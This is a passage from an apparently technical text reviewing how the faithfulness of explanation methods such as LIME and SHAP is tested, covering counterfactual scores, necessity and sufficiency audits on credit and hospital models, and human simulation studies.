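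Ge and colleagues object that two different inputs can become identical after deletion. Take two reviews that differ only in their last word, which is "good" in the positive review and "bad" in the negative one, and suppose an explainer highlights that word in each. Deleting it leaves the same text. If the model classifies this text as positive, only the explanation of the negative review passes the decision-flip test. If the model classifies it as negative, only the explanation of the positive review passes. But exchanging "good" and "bad" changes the class of either review, so the last word mattered in both.

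Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the model gives the positive class a probability of 0.95 with "good", 0.80 with no last word and 0.10 with "bad". The comprehensiveness of "good" is then 0.15, while that of "bad" is 0.70. These scores are a fair measure of what happens without the word, since the rest of the text was already positive and the model hardly needed "good". But deletion is only one of many alternatives to "good", and the score depends heavily on which one the tester picks.

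### Searching over the highlighted features

Ge and colleagues test whether the highlighted feature values are necessary for the prediction by looking for other values of those features that would change it, while leaving all the other features as they were. In their example, a model predicts that a person is a student, and the explainer highlights the age group 10–16. The tester tries the other age groups and finds a counterfactual: 35–48 changes the predicted occupation.

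For categorical features, the search is exhaustive. The program goes through every combination of values of the highlighted features and stops at the first one that changes the class. If there is none, it picks a combination at random and records a failure. The faithfulness score is

$$C=\frac{\text{validity}}{\text{proximity}}=\frac{\sum_i I(\hat y_i\ne\hat y_i^{\,cf})}{\sum_i \mathrm{dist}(x_i,x_i^{cf})}$$

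where $\hat y_i$ is the class that the model predicts for the original input $x_i$, $\hat y_i^{\,cf}$ is the class that it predicts for the altered input $x_i^{cf}$, and $I$ is 1 if the class changed and 0 otherwise. Validity is thus the share of inputs for which the search succeeded, and proximity is the average distance between the original and altered inputs. An explainer scores well if its chosen features can change many predictions with small alterations. The ratio treats halving the distance as equal in value to doubling the success rate, which is a convention with no particular justification.

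Trying every word in the vocabulary at several positions would take too long. For text, Ge and colleagues therefore alter the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents words. Starting from random values, a gradient search minimises

$$\sum_{j}\lVert \mathbf w_{j}-\mathbf w_{j}^{cf}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,p(\hat y\mid x^{cf})$$

where $\mathbf w_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th highlighted word and $\mathbf w_j^{cf}$ is its altered version. The first term keeps the alteration small, and the second lowers the probability of the original class. Nothing guarantees that the class will change, so some results are only attempted counterfactuals.

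The soft score replaces the count of changed classes with the average fall in the probability of the original class, so an alteration that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6 gets partial credit. Ge and colleagues recommend it only for two-class problems, because with more classes the model can change its prediction even when the original class has become more probable.

### How six explainers ranked

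Ge and colleagues trained one logistic regression on Adults, a set of 15,682 census records with twelve features, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained another on about 10,400 movie-review excerpts. The census model was right in 78% of test cases and the review model in 71%.

The explainers included LIME and Anchor, which searches for a rule that fixes the prediction almost regardless of the other features. Omission deletes one feature at a time and records the effect on the prediction. Decision Boundary samples around the input and picks the sample that crosses the boundary with the fewest edits. The comparison also included random choice as the lower baseline and the logistic regression's own important features as the gold standard.

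Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Six explainers make only fifteen pairs, so each swapped pair lowers tau by 0.13.

| Measure | Tau on Adults | Tau on Movie Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual score | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.73 | 0.73 |
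| Sufficiency | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Decision-flip ratio | 0.47 | 0.60 |

On Movie Reviews, the scores of 0.87 and 0.73 differ by one wrongly ranked pair of explainers. Both measures wrongly rank Omission above random choice, and comprehensiveness also wrongly ranks it above Decision Boundary. These three explainers are the worst and found between 5% and 9% of the gold-standard words. Every measure in the table ranks the best three correctly.

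Sufficiency may have done just as well. Its printed scores for Movie Reviews put only one pair in the wrong order, which would give a tau of 0.87 rather than the reported 0.60. The printed ranks don't match those scores, and they don't give 0.60 either.

The result on Adults is better evidence for the counterfactual test. LIME found the gold-standard feature in 65% of cases, against 32% for Decision Boundary and 23% for Anchor, but comprehensiveness ranked LIME below both. The counterfactual score ranked all three correctly. Its perfect tau was partly luck, because Omission's validity beat that of random choice by 0.0689 to 0.0682, a difference of one record in a test set of about 1,568.

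Ge and colleagues also tested two-feature explanations on Adults, with only four explainers. The soft score ranked all four correctly, while the three erasure measures each put one of the six pairs in the wrong order. The margin was again small, with Anchor at 0.0702 and LIME at 0.0699.

### Validity or proximity?

In the exhaustive search on Adults, proximity was 1.414 for every explainer. Ge and colleagues coded each category as a separate 0 or 1, so replacing one category with another always gives a distance of $\sqrt2$. Dividing by a constant cannot change a ranking, so the perfect result comes from validity alone. Distance did help the soft score on Adults, which uses altered embeddings. The average fall in probability ranked Anchor just above Decision Boundary, but the alterations to Anchor's features were much larger, and dividing by distance corrected the order.

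On Movie Reviews, proximity distinguished the explainers better than the rate of class changes did. The gradient search changed the predicted class in 87% of cases even when it altered randomly chosen words, so a better explainer could not raise that rate by much. The average distance varied much more, from 0.157 for random words to 0.078 for the gold standard.

The printed validity of the gold standard, 0.1099, appears to be an error. Multiplying its score of 12.2585 by its proximity of 0.0775 gives about 0.95, and the same calculation reproduces the printed validity of the other five explainers. The soft scores for Movie Reviews also depart from their definition, because they equal one divided by proximity and omit the fall in probability. Recalculating them from the printed components changes the values but not their order.

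The results for Omission are harder to explain. Each explanation in the main comparison on Adults named one feature, and Omission is supposed to choose the feature whose deletion changes the probability most, so its comprehensiveness should be very high. It scored 0.03, compared with 0.17 for the gold standard, and found the gold-standard feature in only 10% of cases. Perhaps Omission also counted deletions that raised the probability, or deleted features differently from the comprehensiveness measure.

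Even in a linear model, the most important feature can be defined in more than one way. Sarpong and Commey point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that every additive attribution compares the input with some reference, such as zero or the population average. An income slightly above average contributes little relative to the average but may contribute a lot relative to zero. Researchers therefore have to choose a reference before they know which features an explainer should identify as important.

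### From a linear model to a deep network

In a logistic regression, changing a feature by a given amount has the same effect on the log-odds whatever the values of the other features. The model therefore cannot contain interactions like those in the OR and AND models of the previous section, or pairs of features that compensate for each other's removal, as in Shanklin and colleagues' example. Deep networks can contain both. A test of faithfulness that fails on a linear model deserves little trust on a deep network, but one that passes may still handle interactions badly.

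The linear model also makes the gradient search easy to analyse. Ge and colleagues join the embeddings of all the words in a review into one long input, so the model has a separate weight vector $\mathbf v_j$ for each position $j$. If the log-odds are $m$, the smallest alteration of the word at position $j$ that reaches the decision boundary has length

$$\frac{|m|}{\lVert\mathbf v_j\rVert}$$

The word itself doesn't appear in this formula, so the word that needs the smallest change is the one at the position with the largest weights, even if it contributed nothing to the prediction. Proximity thus measures how sensitive the model is to a position, which may differ from how much the word there contributed.

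The gradient search can also stop at any point in the embedding space, and hardly any of those points represent a word. Zheng and Pamuksuz (2024), in *SCENE*, raise the same objection to tests that add random noise to embeddings. When altering an embedding changes the predicted class, the model may depend on the highlighted word, or it may only be reacting to an input that no text could produce.

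### Replacing words with words

Zheng and Pamuksuz use real words instead. They hide the five words that an explainer ranks highest and let BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, propose replacements, producing ten altered versions of each review. BERT might turn "I love this movie, the cast was great" into "I hate this movie, the cast was awful", but also into "I like this movie, the cast was awesome". The second version keeps the sentiment, so it will lower the score of an explainer that chose the right words. Zheng and Pamuksuz call all these versions "soft counterfactuals" because they need not change the class. They score each explainer by how much the classifier's output for the original class falls on average, with and without dividing by the distance between the sentences.

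Ten explainers were applied to three types of neural network, and the scores were compared with words that people had marked as important. On a Transformer, the rank correlation was 0.87 for the average fall and 0.69 for the version divided by distance. On a recurrent and a convolutional network, the correlations were between 0.13 and 0.16.

The human markings are a standard of plausibility, so these figures don't show that SCENE measures faithfulness. If a Transformer relied on words that people overlook, a faithful explainer would match the markings poorly. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also distinguishes human annotation, which tests plausibility, from answers that follow from how the data were generated, which can test fidelity.

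The correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. Four of the nineteen Transformer rows that Zheng and Pamuksuz compare have identical scores, so the comparison has fewer than nineteen independent cases. One average fall on the Transformer is 1.25, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the scores must be on some other scale. On the other two networks, the average fall never exceeded 0.0005. The reviews average 773 words, and replacing five words barely affected those models, so there were almost no differences to rank.

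There is better evidence that the choice of replacement matters. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) ranks attribution methods by how much of a text one must replace before the label changes, starting with the words each method scores highest. It compares seven ways of replacing words, three of which use a counterfactual generator, on 200 examples. All seven gave similar rankings with a model fine-tuned for the task, but only the three generator-based ones agreed closely with an off-the-shelf language model. Generator-based replacement was therefore more consistent than deletion or masking, but this doesn't show that its rankings are correct, because the three methods are similar and could all be wrong in the same way.

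### Planting the answer in the data or the model

Researchers who want a known answer for a more complex model often build it into the training data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books and treats the shape's outline as the correct explanation. This assumes the trained network bases its decision on the shape, which the random colours, sizes and positions make plausible but don't prove.

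*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic data with networks whose weights the researchers set by hand, because a trained model may not follow the rule planted in its data. The important features are then known from the model itself, as they are with logistic regression. However, a handcrafted network may have little in common with one that has learned from data.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees, which are transparent but can represent interactions. They trained one tree on images of simple shapes against a black background and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. The explanation of a prediction consisted of the pixels tested along the tree's path to that prediction, weighted by how much each split had sorted the training data. They took this explanation to be perfect, so a reliable metric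 should have given it a perfect score.

| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use. They attribute the lower scores on textured images to unrealistic inputs, since blacking out a patch disrupts a textured image more. Region Perturbation doesn't fit this account, as its score rose slightly on these images.

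The trees certainly used those pixels, but the weights are open to doubt. Infidelity is zero only if the scores predict how the output changes for this particular input, and a pixel's usefulness in sorting the training data doesn't measure that. The explanation could therefore be right about which pixels mattered and still have high infidelity. The experiment shows that the metrics can score a reasonable explanation poorly, but not whether they would rank it above a worse one, which is what Ge and colleagues tested.

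Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test faithfulness metrics on language models that explain their answers in words. They alter a model so that one version gives Berlin as the capital of France and another gives London. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. A metric succeeds if it scores a version's own reason above the other version's, which guessing would do half the time.

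None of the metrics consistently beat guessing across four tasks and two models. The best, which rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, was significantly better than guessing in five of the eight task-model combinations. A yes-or-no counterfactual test, which inserts a random adjective or adverb into the question, never succeeded. An explanation fails this test if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the inserted word. Zaman and Srivastava wrote both explanations before inserting the word, so the two would nearly always get the same mark, and a tie counts as a failure. The test therefore scored zero because it cannot separate the two explanations, which is not evidence that it prefers false ones. Graded versions of four other metrics did far better than their yes-or-no versions, which supports Ge and colleagues' use of a soft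 score.

Even here, the answer treated as known was not always reliable. If a model has truly taken on an altered fact, the matching explanation should be more predictable to it than the other one. On one of the four tasks, analogies between countries and their cities, this was true less than half the time.

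## Testing LIME and SHAP on ordinary classifiers

Most models that banks and hospitals use have neither readable weights nor a correct feature ranking planted in advance, so an auditor can't directly check whether LIME's or SHAP's ranking is right. The auditor can still test how the prediction responds when the top-ranked features change, and when they stay fixed while others change. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues did this for four classifiers, using counterfactual generators to make the changes.

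Their audit applies the necessity and sufficiency tests described earlier to the k-th ranked feature of each input. If the auditor requests $n$ counterfactuals for each of $N$ inputs, the scores are

$$\text{Necessity}=\frac{V_{\text{only}}}{nN},\qquad \text{Sufficiency}=\frac{V_{\text{all}}}{nN}-\frac{V_{\text{frozen}}}{nN}$$

Each $V$ is the number of distinct valid counterfactuals the generator finds. For $V_{\text{only}}$ it may change only the k-th feature, for $V_{\text{all}}$ it may change any feature, and for $V_{\text{frozen}}$ it may change any feature except the k-th. Subtracting from the success rate with all features free, rather than from 1, allows for a generator that sometimes fails even without restrictions.

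In a hypothetical example, a bank audits 200 refusals and requests four counterfactuals for each, so $nN$ is 800. Changing only the top-ranked feature gives 240 valid counterfactuals, so the necessity is 240/800 = 0.30. The generator finds 792 counterfactuals when it can change any feature and 776 when the top-ranked feature is frozen, so the sufficiency is 792/800 − 776/800 = 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02.

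### Necessity on three datasets

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues trained one classifier on each of three public datasets. Adult-Income has eight features from the 1994 census, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. LendingClub has eight features and covers loans that a peer-to-peer lender arranged between 2007 and 2011. The model predicts whether the borrower will repay. German-Credit has 20 features, and the model predicts whether a borrower is a good or bad credit risk.

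For each dataset, LIME and Kernel SHAP each ranked the features of 200 random test inputs. One, two, four, six or eight counterfactuals per input were then requested from DiCE and from the method of Wachter and colleagues. The Wachter method has no diversity term, so it was run repeatedly from new random starting points.

On German-Credit, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. When the generator could change every feature outside the top three, it almost always found a counterfactual. The pattern was weaker on Adult-Income.

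The comparison with the remaining features is lopsided because, on German-Credit, it sets one feature against 17, which the generator may change in any combination. If each of the 17 could reverse the decision alone for only 10% of applicants, independently of the others, at least one would succeed for 83% of applicants, even without combinations. The near-perfect success of the remaining features therefore doesn't show that LIME or SHAP overlooked an important one. A fairer control would compare the top feature with one random feature, or the top three with three random features.

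Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, except for the feature that LIME ranked second on Adult-Income, which was usually education. Necessity rose when the generator could change all of the top three features together, but it was still below 100% when more than one counterfactual was requested.

Low necessity may also result from the model itself rather than a bad ranking. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes that necessary reasons for a decision don't always exist. For example, both features of the earlier OR model fail the necessity test. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor has to measure the necessity of every feature, including the low-ranked ones.

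### Loan grade and the number of counterfactuals

LendingClub was different because of one feature, the loan grade. The company assigns each loan one of seven grades, based on the borrower's credit score and other factors, to indicate how likely repayment is. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of the test inputs, and SHAP did so for 73%. When the audit requested one counterfactual per input, changing LIME's top feature alone almost always produced one.

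The loan grade's necessity then fell quickly as the number of requested counterfactuals rose. With DiCE and more than four counterfactuals, the features outside the top three scored higher than the grade. But there are only seven grades, so changing a loan's grade can produce at most six distinct counterfactuals. When the audit requests eight, the grade's necessity cannot exceed 6/8, or 75%, even if every other grade reverses the prediction. For a yes-or-no feature, the limit is 1/8.

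The invented bank example has the same problem. Its 240 counterfactuals could be four each for 60 applicants and none for the other 140. They could also be one each for 160 applicants and two each for the other 40, in which case changing the top-ranked feature would reverse every refusal. Necessity is 0.30 in both cases. Only the results for a single counterfactual measure how often a feature can reverse a decision. This objection doesn't apply to the low scores on German-Credit, since none of the top features exceeded 50% at any number of counterfactuals.

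Some of the failures may also occur because the generator, DiCE, misses counterfactuals that exist. With all features free, DiCE found between 96% and 100% of the requested counterfactuals on these three datasets, but those rates don't measure how often it misses a solution when it is allowed to change only one feature. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* describes computing necessary and sufficient reasons as generally intractable, which justifies a heuristic search over many features. A heuristic is harder to justify for a single feature such as the loan grade, because an auditor could try every value.

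### Explaining a score and testing a decision

The audit also tests LIME and SHAP against changes in the predicted class, although they usually explain the model's numerical output, such as a probability. If a model gives an applicant a 99% probability of being a bad risk, and changing one feature lowers this to 60%, that feature has a large effect but still fails the test because the predicted class is the same.

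*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) shows how far the two can diverge. Its example has three features, each 0 or 1, and a system that makes a positive decision when the score is at least 1:

$$\text{score}=A_1+A_2+10A_1A_3+10A_2A_3$$

At the input (1,1,1) the score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so $A_3$ ranks first. Setting $A_3$ to zero cuts the score to 2 but doesn't change the decision. $A_3$ can never affect the decision, because the score is at least 1 if either of the other features is 1, and 0 if both are 0, whatever the value of $A_3$. Reversing the decision requires changing both $A_1$ and $A_2$.

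SHAP's explanation of the score is correct here, but its ranking would badly mislead someone who wants to know why the system made its decision. A necessity test would catch this problem. To test the explanation of the score, an auditor should instead record how much the output falls, as Ge and colleagues did with their soft score.

### Sufficiency close to zero

On Adult-Income and German-Credit, the generator still found nearly all the requested counterfactuals (up to eight per input) with a top-ranked feature frozen, so sufficiency was close to zero. Freezing all of the top three features gave similarly low scores. On LendingClub, freezing the top feature made it harder for DiCE to find several counterfactuals, but sufficiency stayed below 20%.

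Each valid counterfactual found without changing the top three features proves that their values don't guarantee the prediction. An applicant who is given three reasons for a decision should therefore not conclude that those three alone determined it.

They are much weaker evidence that LIME and SHAP chose the wrong features. A good generator finds even rare counterfactuals, so almost any feature will get a low score, and the test cannot distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. Even the loan grade scored low, although changing it alone was nearly always enough to reverse the prediction.

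The Wachter method gave higher sufficiency scores on LendingClub because it often couldn't find enough different counterfactuals when Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues froze the top feature and requested more than one. The formula counts these failures as evidence of sufficiency. A poor search can therefore raise sufficiency scores, and it also lowers necessity scores, regardless of how the model behaves.

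### A hospital model with 222 features

The fourth classifier predicts whether a patient who arrives at an emergency department will be admitted to hospital. Its 222 features are 13 triage measurements of how ill the patient is, nine demographic details, and 200 yes-or-no entries for complaints. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues reproduced a neural network from earlier medical research and trained it on about 252,000 cases. Its precision and recall were both 0.81. They audited 200 of its predictions, this time with DiCE only.

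SHAP's ranking again agreed with necessity, but LIME's did not. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about 26% of the patients, the third-ranked feature was the Emergency Severity Index, the urgency level a triage nurse assigns. LIME may have ranked it too low. However, LIME tended to rank complaints highly, and a yes-or-no complaint can produce only one counterfactual, so the scoring rule could explain part of the gap.

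None of the top three features was sufficient. DiCE found 68% of the requested counterfactuals at eight per patient, whether or not it had to keep a top feature fixed. When it could change all 222 features, it still found the full set of eight for only 53 of the 200 patients. Because the search fails this often without restrictions, its failures when it can change only one feature are weak evidence about the model.

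LIME and SHAP also disagreed with each other. The correlation between their average importance scores was almost zero, although they had agreed well on the smaller datasets. LIME might reassure an auditor looking for discrimination, because it gave complaints more weight than demographic details, but SHAP and the counterfactuals both ranked demographic details as more important. The disagreement over complaints is partly an artefact, because SHAP scored many of them close to zero and the audit gave tied features the worst rank in the tie. The disagreement over demographic details matters more and would be easy to investigate by changing only those details and checking whether the prediction changes.

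### Counting changed features as a rival explanation

Features can also be ranked by the share of counterfactuals in which each one changed. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues averaged these shares over many inputs and compared them with the average scores from LIME and SHAP.

On LendingClub, the methods agreed fairly well because they all relied on the loan grade. On Adult-Income, agreement weakened as the number of counterfactuals grew. On German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE's counts and either LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 for every number of counterfactuals, and it could become negative as the number increased.

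On German-Credit, DiCE most often changed the number of credits a person already has at the bank and the number of people they support. These features ranked first and second by count for 98% of the test inputs, although LIME ranked them only 13th and 18th on average. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the counts reflect necessity while LIME and SHAP reflect sufficiency. But it would be odd for the same two features to be the most necessary ones for nearly every borrower, and the pattern may have more to do with which changes DiCE penalizes least. The Wachter method, applied to the same model, most often changed the credit amount, which LIME ranked 16th. Its counts agreed moderately with LIME and SHAP, and less well with DiCE's counts.

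The choice of generator also mattered in another study of German credit data. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) describes a method that divides the change in a model's output among the features that a counterfactual altered. In its example, the same feature received the largest share with Growing Spheres and with a genetic algorithm, but a different feature did with DiCE. The rule for dividing the change never affected which feature ranked first.

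DiCE's diversity term can inflate the counts. It rewards sets of counterfactuals that change different features, so requesting more counterfactuals brings in features that the prediction hardly depends on. Unnecessary changes, as in the earlier continuous example, can also inflate the counts. The search procedure in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* removes these by checking, each time it reverses the decision, whether a subset of the changes would also reverse it. Counting only the features that remain would bring the score closer to measuring necessity.

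Counterfactual change counts and SHAP scores sometimes agree on which features matter most. In *FLEX*, Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025) trained a random forest to predict the severity of traffic accidents in Addis Ababa from 11 categorical features. They generated ten DiCE counterfactuals for each of 200 severe accidents and counted how often each feature changed. Driving experience, the cause of the accident and the type of junction changed most often, and SHAP ranked the same three features highest, in a different order. The overall agreement is moderate, though Keshtmand and colleagues call it high. The printed ranks of nine features give a Kendall's tau of 0.56, with eight of the 36 pairs in opposite orders.

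More than 70% of these counterfactuals changed no more than two features, which probably helped, since counterfactuals with fewer changes are less likely to include irrelevant ones. The counts also varied widely between accidents. The average for driving experience was 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to any particular accident.

### Later audits

In *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) criticise comparing the top three features with all the rest, and rank every feature instead. They also replace the search with sampling, which measures how often changing a feature's value changes the class rather than whether a generator can find one example. For necessity, they take nearby cases that share the input's class and its value for the feature, change that value,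 and count how many cases leave the class. For sufficiency, they take nearby cases from the other class, give them the input's value, and count how many switch to the input's class.

They applied this to three medical datasets with a linear classifier and compared the resulting ranks with those from SHAP, LIME and DiCE's counts. The table gives the average Kendall's tau with necessity, over several ways of choosing the samples each method uses.

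| Method | Heart disease (13 features) | Cervical cancer (24 features) | Diabetes (7 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| DiCE counts | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

All the correlations are positive, which supports the earlier finding that higher-ranked features are generally more necessary. But they are far from perfect, even though a linear classifier should be easy to explain. The figures for sufficiency are broadly similar.

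SHAP matched necessity better than DiCE's counts did on all three datasets, even though Pawar and colleagues chose the number of counterfactuals, 200, to make DiCE's correlations as high as possible. This fits poorly with the theory that counterfactual methods measure necessity while SHAP measures something closer to sufficiency. SHAP's correlation with necessity also depended heavily on the comparison samples. On heart disease, it was 0.61 when the samples came from the opposite class and 0.20 when they came from the input's own class. A claim about whether SHAP identifies necessary features is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the comparison samples.

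In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) carried out a similar audit in geology. Their classifiers use 35 attributes, many of them experts' ratings of seismic data, to predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. They too sampled changes instead of searching for counterfactuals, because they expected DiCE to struggle with so many features and so few cases.

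They consider an explanation robust if necessity and sufficiency both decline with each step down the feature ranking. This is a strict standard, since a model's most necessary feature need not be its most sufficient. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) also defines a joint measure for time series, the probability that keeping only the highlighted parts preserves the prediction and that removing them changes it. In the OR model discussed earlier, either feature alone would score zero because removing it never changes the output.

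In the geological audit, SHAP's ranking agreed with sufficiency for all four classifiers, but the results for necessity were mixed. For two classifiers, the second-ranked feature was more necessary than the first under both LIME's and SHAP's rankings. One was a naive Bayes model and the other was a weighted vote in which a naive Bayes model held five of the seven votes, so the two failures are hardly independent. For the random forest, both explainers' rankings agreed with necessity.

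Chowdhury and colleagues computed one necessity score per feature for the whole dataset, then averaged the scores of whichever features LIME or SHAP had placed at a given rank. They did not test each feature on the case for which it was ranked. An explainer that correctly identified an unusual reason for an unusual site's classification would therefore score worse. The reversals show that the rankings differed from the overall pattern of necessity, but do not show that they were wrong about the individual sites.

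## Testing whether explanations help people predict the model on changed inputs

A simulation test measures how often people who have seen an explanation correctly predict what the model will do. A refused applicant who reads an explanation, for example, may wrongly expect that changing the top-ranked feature will help. An audit doesn't test for this mistake, because it compares a feature's rank with the model's response to a change and doesn't require anyone to read the explanation.

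In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's prediction and an explanation of that prediction, and then predicts the model's output for a changed version of the input. Hase and Bansal (2020) wrote in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that they knew of no earlier study that had measured counterfactual simulation for machine-learning models.

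An automatic test uses an expectation fixed in advance, for example that deleting the top features should lower the output. A person can predict how the model will respond to any altered input, including one that changes several features at once or swaps a word for a near-synonym. But the accuracy of these predictions also depends on the person's skill and on how the explanation is displayed. Someone may answer wrongly because the explanation is unfaithful or because they misread a faithful one. They may also answer correctly without using the explanation, for example because they already know that graduates tend to earn more.

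### A test with students

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified movie-review excerpts and another classified the Adult census records. In the first round of the counterfactual test, students saw up to 32 inputs, each with its true label, the model's prediction and an altered version, and predicted how the model would classify the altered version. In the second round, they answered the same questions with explanations of the original predictions. Guessing the true label didn't help, because the test contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions from each class. The model's prediction stayed the same for half of the altered inputs.

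Without explanations, the students were right 63.1% of the time. The table gives the change in the second round.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.3 | ±10.6 |
| Anchor | +5.7 | ±7.9 |
| Decision Boundary | +2.5 | ±11.6 |
| Prototype | +9.5 | ±8.6 |
| All four combined | +7.4 | ±9.4 |

Only Prototype clearly improved accuracy on counterfactual questions. It explains a prediction by pointing to a similar training case, and it works only with a model built around such cases, so its success is weak evidence about post-hoc explainers. The improvement may also be due to chance. If five independent methods had no effect, at least one would reach Prototype's p-value of 0.032 about 15% of the time. LIME improved accuracy on the census data by 11.3 points, with a margin of error of 8.8, but that figure pools forward and counterfactual questions.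 No group answered twice without explanations, so part of any gain could come from seeing the questions a second time.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. On the movie reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for the census data was similar. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's case against judging explanations by people's opinions, although the data don't rule out a weak link between ratings and accuracy.

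In one movie review, replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" switched the model's prediction from positive to negative. LIME had given each of the three original words a weight below 0.04, against a constant of 0.91, so a reader had no reason to expect the switch. However, the altered review contains the unnatural phrase "vibrant with devoid events", and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that their altered reviews regularly fall outside the data distribution.

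### Why a positive SHAP value is not a slope

In the earlier loan example, income had a SHAP value of −0.25. That value measures the effect of knowing the applicant's income compared with not knowing it, so it doesn't show an applicant hoping for a pay rise how the model's output would change if their income rose from £30,000 to £31,000.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, built a task around this difference, following an argument in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They generated data from functions of two features:

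$$y=30\pm\bigl[(x_1-a)^2-(x_2-b)^2\bigr]$$

For each function, they drew $a$ and $b$ at random between 10 and 15 and picked the sign at random. They then trained a LightGBM regressor, which combines many small decision trees, on 5,000 points. The question was always whether the model's output would rise if $x_2$ increased and $x_1$ stayed the same. Every question used a new function and a new model, so memorising one function's shape did not help.

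If the sign is plus, $b=12$ and the model has learned the function exactly, the second feature contributes $-(x_2-12)^2$. Its training values are spread evenly between 7 and 17, so this contribution averages about −8.3. At both $x_2=11$ and $x_2=13$, the contribution is −1, which is 7.3 above the average, so the SHAP value is +7.3. But increasing $x_2$ from 11 moves it towards the peak at 12 and raises the output, while increasing it from 13 lowers the output.

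LIME fits a line near the input, and the line slopes upwards at 11 and downwards at 13 only if the surrogate uses the feature's numerical value. With LIME's default binning, the ranges on either side of the peak would get similar scores. LIME did so well on this task that Chen and colleagues almost certainly had the binning switched off.

### Software agents and crowd workers

Chen and colleagues gave the task to software agents and to 80 crowd workers, 20 for each condition. Each agent was a small neural network that received the two feature values, the model's output and one type of explanation, and learned the task from examples. The workers saw the features described as the height and length of a piece of furniture and the output as its price. They answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it.

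| Explanation | Agent, 4 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.9% ± 1.7 | 99.7% ± 0.1 | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 56.3% ± 2.3 | 64.9% ± 3.1 | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| Additive model's own scores | 56.0% ± 2.1 | 63.5% ± 1.8 | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| None | 52.1% ± 1.6 | 60.3% ± 2.9 | 48.6% ± 5.6 |

The agents' margins are standard errors over three data splits, and the crowd workers' margins are 95% confidence intervals. The agent that used SHAP scored 52.5% with 16 training examples, slightly worse than with four.

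Comparing agents with people helps show whether errors come from the explanation or from the reader. The LIME scores contained almost everything needed to answer, so the workers' errors came mostly from how they used the scores. The workers' results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 points, and Chen and colleagues believe that many workers learned to use the scores while others never did. Poor results with SHAP can't be attributed to the readers, since even an agent with 1,000 examples did little better than one without an explanation.

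The workers who saw SHAP values did worse than chance, with a confidence interval entirely below 50%. They did not differ significantly from the workers who saw no explanation, so this result does not show that SHAP misled them.

The pilot studies give more direct evidence of misreading. The instructions at first said that a positive score means the measurement contributes to a high price. This is correct, but many participants took it to mean that increasing the length would increase the price. Chen and colleagues then shortened the definition so that workers would learn from the feedback instead. The wording of one instruction can therefore affect the result of a simulation test.

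An agent's accuracy doesn't measure faithfulness either. If LIME's coefficients all had the wrong sign, an agent would learn to reverse them and score just as well, but a person who took the signs as correct would nearly always be wrong. How quickly accuracy improves also depends on the agent. When Chen and colleagues used LightGBM as the agent with LIME explanations, its accuracy was still near chance after 16 examples but reached 99.6% after 64.

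LIME's advantage applies only to a question about slopes. In another of their experiments, crowd workers had to detect a fault in the training data, where the average age had replaced some people's real ages. The workers were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP and 48.0% with LIME.

### Asking people to change the prediction

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) is a larger and more recent study, in which 340 people worked with neural networks that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. In some trials, people predicted the class. In others, they had to find a counterfactual themselves by changing one attribute so that the network would predict the other class. The explanation was a list of linear weights, a decision tree or both.

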